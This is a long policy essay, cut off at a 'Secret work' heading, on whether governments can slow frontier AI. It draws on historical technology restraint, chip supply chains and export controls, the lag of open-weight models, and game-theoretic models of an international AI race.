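Emrys Schoemaker, of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, applied this in 2026 to countries that will probably never have a frontier company. Within two weeks that July, the United Nations opened a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded American standards body, and China launched a cooperation body aimed at poorer countries. An American-led coalition already decided which countries could buy advanced chips. Schoemaker argues that these options lead a government to believe it can only choose a patron. Europe can bargain because it has a large market and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the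 machines needed for the most advanced chips, but a poor country has much less to bargain with.

The choice depends mainly on how a government expects the technology to develop. A government that expects the leading companies to stay far ahead permanently has strong reason to pick a patron now. One that expects cheap open-weight models to remain good enough for most purposes could join its neighbours in pooling money, buying computing power and bargaining. African states set up a joint AI council for this purpose in November 2025, after announcing a $60 billion fund, though Schoemaker admits that little of the money has materialised.

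This is convincing about how countries use AI and the terms on which they buy it, but it doesn't show that they could affect how fast frontier AI advances. A government that refuses to call AI development inevitable still has no chips to withhold.

### Learning from technologies that people gave up

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who feared AI would destroy humanity were mostly trying to build a safe version first, and that trying not to build the dangerous one was at least worth considering. Past cases of restraint are informative only if people had a strong incentive to develop the technology. In one such case, an American regulation effectively blocked vaccines against strep A from 1979 to 2006, while the bacterium was killing around half a million people a year. The regulation was probably a mistake, but it shows that regulators can hold back a very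 valuable technology for decades.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies being held back, but says many need much more analysis. The Verfassungsblog essay describes dozens of them. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network.

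Some of the other cases are accidents. People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These accidents count against strong determinism, but they don't show that a society can hold a technology back on purpose. The causes are also disputable. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries seem a more likely explanation.

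In the next four cases people deliberately held back, and the historical record shows who could check on them and what they gave up.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but shelved the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical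 research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially within three or four years as the feared dangers did not appear. Meanwhile, Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and scientists had to use such strains for some of the riskier experiments.

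Colleagues, university committees and the NIH checked that scientists followed the rules, and those who didn't risked losing their grants. Enforcement was imperfect. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and afterwards destroyed the results. The rules also didn't cover genes built chemically. Scientists working with the new company Genentech built the human insulin gene this way and succeeded in 1978. A rival team from Harvard, working with natural human DNA, had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. The strictest rules therefore put one competitor at a disadvantage, but the overall loss was small, perhaps a year or two on some projects, and diabetics could still use insulin from pigs and cattle.

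The early part of the episode most resembles AI. The people who warned of the danger knew the technology best, there was little evidence of harm, and a short delay gave safety work time to catch up, much as Amodei hopes a delay will for AI. But in 1974 the biologists' field had hardly any industry, and a single public agency paid for much of their work. Frontier AI companies rely on private investors and compete for customers, so no funder can discipline them all.

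### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments then banned cloning a human baby. Britain passed its ban in 2001, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. There is no global treaty, and the US Congress debated a federal ban for years without passing one. Even so, nobody has produced a verified human clone in nearly thirty years. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, claimed in 2002 to have cloned a human but never provided a DNA test.

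Technical difficulty partly explains why nobody is known to have cloned a human. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and few doctors would accept such odds with human pregnancies. But Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the difficulty can probably be overcome. No inspectorate could watch every fertility clinic in the world, but a scientist who cloned someone in secret would gain no fame, and one who announced it would invite a DNA test and prosecution. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui was prosecuted after announcing in 2018 the birth of the first babies with edited genes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. One determined person was enough to break the norm against editing babies, but no rush of imitators followed.

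Society gave up very little by forgoing human reproductive cloning. Few people want a clone, infertile couples have other options, and cloning is no use to an army. Scientists also kept much of what they valued, because several countries, including Britain, let them clone early embryos for stem-cell research. The case is therefore a better guide to banning a specific use of AI that most people find repellent and few would pay for than to slowing general AI capability, which almost everyone in the industry wants more of.

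### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the agreement, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and the restraint has now lasted more than three decades.

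CFCs were useful and profitable, but giving them up turned out to mean only a modest loss because chemical companies found substitutes, which DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell. The Montreal Protocol also banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. A country that refused to join could therefore lose more than one that gave up CFCs, the opposite of what we would expect if the inevitability argument were right.

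Governments reported their own production, and scientists could check the total by measuring the air. These measurements exposed cheating, though only after several years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

AI resembles CFCs in one important way, since a handful of companies dominate its development, just as a handful made most of the world's CFCs and negotiators knew whom to regulate. The differences are larger. A less capable model cannot be sold as a full substitute for a more capable one. A secret training run leaves nothing in the air for a distant station to measure, although a large data centre does use a lot of electricity. A little cheating on CFCs barely delays the recovery of the ozone layer, while a single hidden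 project could lead AI development.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

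The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that was presented as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

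The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for Amodei's January position. The Soviets signed the convention, broke it on an enormous scale and hid the extent for well over a decade. Yet the United States doesn't seem to have lost anything by abstaining, since germs are slow and unpredictable weapons and it had nuclear ones. American officials thought they were giving up little, so the case offers limited comfort about AI. If advanced AI proves as useful to armies as both Washington and Beijing expect, a hidden programme of the same relative size could be decisive. An AI treaty without inspections would repeat the convention's main mistake. Nuclear arms control is a better model because the parties agreed to inspections.

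### Which cases get counted

Anyone who judges from memory will probably underestimate how often people have held a technology back, because the weapons that states built are much better known than the ones they decided against. Maas adds that when a state drops a promising weapon, people tend to explain the restraint away later by assuming that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

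Lists of restraint have the opposite bias. Their compilers look for restraint, and nobody has a matching list of the tempting technologies that people pursued. Without one, we can't calculate a success rate from 160 cases, because we don't know whether there were 200 such temptations or 20,000. Societies also tend to give up the technologies they can most easily do without, so the successes include too many technologies like cloning and too few like AI. A success can also be temporary or false. In 1978 a historian could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which both superpowers gave up a class of weapons, but the Soviet Union was secretly continuing its program.

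Even heavily discounted for all this, the record refutes the general rule that somebody always builds whatever is valuable and possible. It is some evidence that bans on particular uses can work, and that short delays can work when a few leading developers agree on what to do with the time. It is much weaker evidence that a profitable general-purpose technology can be held back for decades, since none of the four cases involved that.

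Maas identifies conditions that helped hold back technologies in the past and that seemed absent or weaker for AI in 2022. One was a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI clearly lacks this condition, because companies sell every generation of their models. Another was a single institution in charge of the technology, whereas several companies in at least two countries develop frontier AI. The third was public aversion, which may have changed since 2022. In January Amodei wrote that a public backlash against AI was brewing, though he thought much of it was aimed at the wrong things, such as data centres' water use.

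## Who controls the chips, the models and the money

No single institution controls frontier AI, but all the companies that develop it depend on a much smaller group of suppliers, which gives some governments a way to slow or limit it. How long such limits last depends on how quickly other developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips.

### From the lithography machine to the model

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it.

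Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies design. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, and China's SMIC makes chips for Huawei with older lithography machines. Each AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

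The world's AI chips come mainly from five designers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute. The chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres provide much of the rest, and AMD and Huawei have smaller shares.

Most of the finished chips go to a few large cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

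The model developers are at the end of the chain, with about five leading ones in the United States and six in China. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which are also their competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents from both Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

### Who has the compute and who pays for it

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

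| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The rest do other work, such as selecting advertisements or running models for cloud customers. A government that watched only the frontier developers would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips, whose owners could switch some of them to training a frontier model.

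The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

The division between countries is even more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

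Advanced AI costs too much for most newcomers. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute this year, roughly 2% of the country's GDP. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. The $60 billion fund that African states have announced would pay for about one and a half of these, if the money arrived. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less income to spend on catching up.

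### What concentration does for a regulator, and to one

A few companies are easier to regulate than thousands. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not licensed one. This restriction on one company has kept every Chinese chip maker from using the best machines.

Large data centres are hard to hide, too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Inspecting that many sites would require a relatively small inspectorate. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a government with the legal power to inspect it would have plenty of warning.

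But a company that a government can't do without has bargaining power. If five companies own most of the compute and their construction supports economic growth, they can put pressure on a government by threatening to build elsewhere. The political scientists Farrell and Newman, whose work Tran discusses, showed in 2019 that whoever holds a central position in a global network can use it to pressure the others. Governments have done this with chips, and a cloud company could do it to a government whose hospitals run on the company's servers. Tran also points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

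Regulators also need facts that the companies hold. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed how its computing capacity has grown over time. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's capacity at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. A government could order Google to disclose the number, but judging whether a new training method is dangerous takes expertise found mostly inside the companies.

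Concentration therefore helps regulators most when they need to settle a simple physical question, such as whether a machine may leave a port or how much electricity a building uses. It helps much less when they need to know what a model can do, because the company they regulate knows more about that than anyone else.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Concentration helps a regulator only while the few companies it regulates are the only ones with an ability. Open-weight models spread abilities to others. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

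The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. Several flagship models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months using METR's time horizons, though Mozilla openly campaigns for open models.

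The lag seems longer for hacking, probably the ability that worries governments most at present. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

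These comparisons use only models that the public can buy. Companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the real frontier is larger. Even so, the evidence suggests that if a company sells a dangerous ability only to vetted customers, anyone with the hardware will be able to run something comparable within about three to seven months. That may be enough time to repair the most important software, but it isn't enough to pass most laws.

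### The price of using a model

An ability also spreads as it gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C₀ today, its cost after t years is

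C(t) = C₀ / 13ᵗ

At the average rate of 13-fold a year over a capability's life, a task that costs $100 now would cost about $7.70 after one year and $0.59 after two. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a new ability probably gets cheap even sooner than this example suggests. Roodman and Bye think the early decline may be faster partly because companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers.

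The article acknowledges that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr commented that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. Another reader noted that real work also needs retries and a person to check the result, and these don't get 13 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated that prices were falling 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. At any of these rates, small organisations would be able to afford today's expensive abilities in two or three years.

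But this is the price of using models, not the cost of creating them. OpenAI could cut its prices a thousandfold without one more company learning how to train a frontier model. Falling prices determine how many people can afford an ability once somebody is willing to sell it or give it away, but they are little evidence of who can build it without permission.

### The cost of training one

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, which have the requirement halving every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold gain in efficiency a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since one is Amodei's guess and another is based on the prices of using models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds a gain of several-fold a year in the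 literature, but its author doesn't trust the exact numbers.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate, with the training compute needed for a given level of ability falling 60-fold a year, or halving every two months. For each level, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, fits a line through them, and then averages the slopes across levels. The averaging uses subjective weights, and benchmark scores can overstate the ability of models trained with little compute. But the method includes a source of progress that the lower estimates may miss, which is that developers can learn from those ahead of them, for instance by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

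Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this divides the cost of training a model of a given ability by about 4.5 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $220 million next year and $50 million the year after.

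### How long a restriction at the frontier lasts

Suppose a restriction leaves some developers with only 1/R of the compute that the leaders used to reach a certain ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, and the restricted developers get no more chips, they will reach it after

T = ln R / ln g

years. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of g is right:

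| Compute left to the restricted developers | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 13 months |

China's record is a rough check on these figures. The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. With a threefold annual gain, that ratio would imply a lag of about 21 months, but Chinese open-weight models are only three or four months behind. The 60-fold figure implies six months, which is closer. National totals don't reliably indicate the size of any one company's training run, and Chinese developers may also have benefited from distillation and from chips missing from the totals. Still, anyone who plans a chip restriction around the threefold figure is probably expecting too long a delay.

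Restrictions on running models lose their effect at a different rate. If the price of using a model reflects the chips needed to run it, then in about eleven months a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could do as much work at today's level of ability as its rival can do now. By then, the rival would have better models and more chips.

Followers eventually reach any fixed level of ability, but they don't necessarily overtake the leaders, who can use the same improvements on more chips. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A chip restriction may therefore preserve one country's lead for as long as it holds, but only delay the spread of a given dangerous ability, giving governments some months, or perhaps a few years, to prepare.

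### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules often since. The Biden administration wrote a broader rule that would have sorted every country into three tiers, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its newest. The following month the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips not meant for American supply chains.

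The restrictions on chip-making equipment and memory appear to have had the greatest effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Finished chips are much harder to control. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of these chips may have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

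Chinese companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, though members of Congress have proposed restricting this with the Remote Access Security Act. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end roughly equals the middle estimate for smuggling. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its existing rules unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, as banks do.

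### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

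For now, the draft leaves Chinese open-weight models largely alone, but it would give Beijing a way to restrict them later. How fast AI spreads depends in large part on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. By Raschka's figures, without the Chinese models the best open-weight model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

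### Compute as a lever

People who favour controlling compute stress that chips are physical objects made in very few factories. Officials can count them, and nobody can copy them over the internet as they can copy a model's weights. Inspectors might also use them to check that states are keeping their agreements. Critics answer that efficiency gains make each chip more useful every year, and that smuggling and renting have already undone much of American export policy.

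The critics are right about finished chips under today's enforcement. If a third of China's compute was smuggled, the export ban on those chips failed to stop a lot of them, and customs checks in Malaysia, however strict, wouldn't stop a Chinese company from legally renting the same chips in another country. But even with that smuggling, China had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smugglers can't supply extreme ultraviolet machines, which are the size of a bus and need ASML's engineers to keep them running. Export controls work best near the beginning of the supply chain, where substitutes take years to build. They also take longer to have an effect there, because cutting off machines today affects chips made several years from now.

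Efficiency gains are a more serious objection to a fixed limit on the size of training runs than to a restriction on one rival. If developers become three times as efficient each year, the government must cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep a given ability out of reach. At MIRI's rate, it would have to cut the limit by 98% a year. How officials measure chips also matters, because governments tend to write chip rules in operations per second. Over a recent year, the speed of the world's chips by that measure grew only 2.6 times, while the amount of work AI agents could do on them grew 4.6 times.

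If a government limited training runs to 100,000 chips and lowered the limit to keep pace with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, after four years it would have to forbid runs on about 1,200 chips. It could enforce the original limit by watching a few dozen buildings, but to enforce the later one it would have to watch universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

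## When rivals can slow down together

A government that could limit every AI developer within its borders might still choose not to, because it expects a rival country to keep racing. People who make this argument often call the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, two governments that both want to slow down will race anyway unless something changes their incentives. But the incentives may be different when the winner could die along with everyone else. Each government might then be willing to hold back, as long as it is confident enough that the other will too.

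### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the first of these games in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

In a typical version, police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves two years. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by talking, whether the other stays silent (no years instead of one) or talks (two years instead of three). So both talk and serve two years, although they could have served one. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

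*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, illustrates how building nuclear weapons can have the same structure. Suppose the weapons cost a country 1, and a country that alone has them can take 2 from the other. A country that builds alone then gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1. Each country therefore builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up poorer than if neither had built.

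*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the game to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a deer only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the deer than a hare. A hunter who expects the other to stay should stay too, and one who expects the other to chase a hare should do the same. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Hunting hare is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on what the other hunter does.

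Reassurance may be enough to get rivals to slow down together in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a government has to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties for cheating.

### A race with a 50% chance of extinction

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that a race to superintelligence may be a stag hunt. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and the fear is that its makers could lose control of it and everyone could die. In his example, your country is competing with another. If your country builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If your rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, there is more time to make the technology safe, and the risk falls to 10%. He chose these numbers to illustrate the incentives, not as forecasts.

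We also need values for the outcomes. For illustration, we assume that extinction is worth 0 to you, a world order led by you 1, one led by your rival 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. We also assume that if both sides rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| What happens | Your payoff |
|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| You alone rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| The rival alone rushes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
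| Both rush | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

If the rival slows down, you get 0.675 by slowing down too and 0.5 by rushing. If the rival rushes, you get 0.35 by rushing and 0.2 by slowing down. Your best choice is therefore to match the rival's, as in the stag hunt. The rival has the same payoffs if it also considers itself the safer builder, which you can both believe even though you can't both be right.

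Suppose you think the rival will slow down with probability p. Slowing down is better for you when

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p)

which works out as p > 0.15 / 0.325, or about 46%. So you can rationally slow down even if you think the rival is slightly more likely to rush than not. A rival that agreed you were the safer builder would need even less confidence, about 21%, because its own victory would be more dangerous.

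With a threshold like this, expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each government thinks the other is 60% likely to slow down, both slow down. If a year of speeches about winning lowers that estimate to 40%, both rush, even though neither side's interests have changed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry about this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence, and note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies. The evidence about China is mixed, however, because in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

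The payoff of 0.35 when both rush is based on the assumption that only the first superintelligence matters. If the loser's system can also go wrong, and the two failures are independent, humanity survives only if both projects turn out safe, a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Rushing against a rival who rushes is then worth about 0.15, less than the 0.2 from holding back, so slowing down is better whatever the rival does. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, but it depends on whether the first superintelligence would stop a second from doing harm, which nobody knows.

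### Beliefs about the risk decide which game it is

With the same values but lower risks of 5%, 6% and 1%, which are again illustrative, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival slows down, you get 0.95 by rushing and about 0.74 by slowing down. If the rival rushes, you get 0.71 by rushing and 0.47 by slowing down. Rushing is now best whatever the rival does, yet you would both do slightly better if you both slowed down (0.74 each instead of 0.71). If the three risks are scaled up together, the game becomes a stag hunt when they reach about 29%, 35% and 6%.

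That switching point depends heavily on the values. Measured from a shared order, the values above make extinction only three times as bad as your own victory is good, and many people would think extinction far worse than that. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where not building carries no risk, the switch comes when the probability of disaster reaches W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is, both measured from a world in which nobody builds. A 10% risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

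Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a similar result. Despite the title, their race is a prisoner's dilemma only when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here x is the chance that the slower country still comes first, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, and c is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If both countries think the harm is greater than that gain, they can keep to a slower pace together.

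*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that one country is ahead. In one version of its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the winner takes everything. Under these assumptions, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause can hold between two equal rivals who are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, provided each thinks catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If each thinks it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced.

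The models agree partly because they all assume that going faster is more dangerous. Anyone who accepts that assumption still has to say how likely they think a disaster is, and how bad it would be, before calling the race a prisoner's dilemma.

Players act on the risks they believe in, but their payoffs depend on the true risks. If two governments believe the low figures when the high ones are true, both rush and get 0.35, when they could have had 0.675 by slowing down together. Safety research that lowered the true risks from the high figures to the low ones would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma but still leave everyone better off, because rushing in the safer world gives 0.71, more than slowing down together in the dangerous one.

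### Leaders who deny the risk or want to win

Suppose your rival thinks superintelligence carries no risk. It expects a payoff of 1 if it rushes alone, and 0.75 if you both rush or both slow down. It will rush whatever you do, and it has nothing to gain from an agreement. If the risks are in fact the higher ones, your best reply is to rush as well. One government's disbelief in the risk is therefore enough to make both race, and Carlsmith accepts that this is worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would at least want an enforceable deal.

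Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. The evidence of growing concern is stronger for researchers and the public than for the leaders who would have to decide whether to slow down.

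A leader can also accept the risk and still want to win for the sake of winning. With the 50%, 60% and 10% risks, a leader who values their own victory at more than 1.35, or 1.8 times as much as a shared order, does better by racing when the rival slows down. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma even at high risk. Above 2.3, or about three times the value of a shared order, the leader would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint and would refuse even a deal that nobody could break. A leader could plausibly have such preferences. A commenter on the August post pointed out that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly might mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

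Someone who dreads a Chinese or American victory has reason to demand more reassurance before slowing down, but not to reject a mutual slowdown that they expect the other side to keep. If you think a world led by your rival would be as bad as extinction, you need to be 59% sure that the rival will slow down before you do the same, up from 46%. But if the rival does slow down, slowing down is still your best reply.

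### More players, and the politics inside them

With more than two players, the least cautious one can decide the outcome. Suppose you have five rivals, any of which could spoil the slowdown by rushing, and the payoffs stay the same. If they decide independently, each must be about 86% likely to slow down for you to be 46% sure that all five will. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with human-like general ability. Very few of those projects could afford the chips for a frontier model today, and Roussel and colleagues use the concentration of computing power to justify a model with two players. That assumption is reasonable for now but will become less so as training gets cheaper.

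A country is also not a single player. An American president's party has to win elections, and it may prefer a visible lead before the next vote to a lower risk years later. A successor can also abandon an agreement. If a rival thinks today's president is 80% likely to honour one and the next president 60% likely, it might put the chance that both will at 48%, barely above the threshold. The country also depends on the AI companies for growth and expertise, which is a further complication.

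### Secret work

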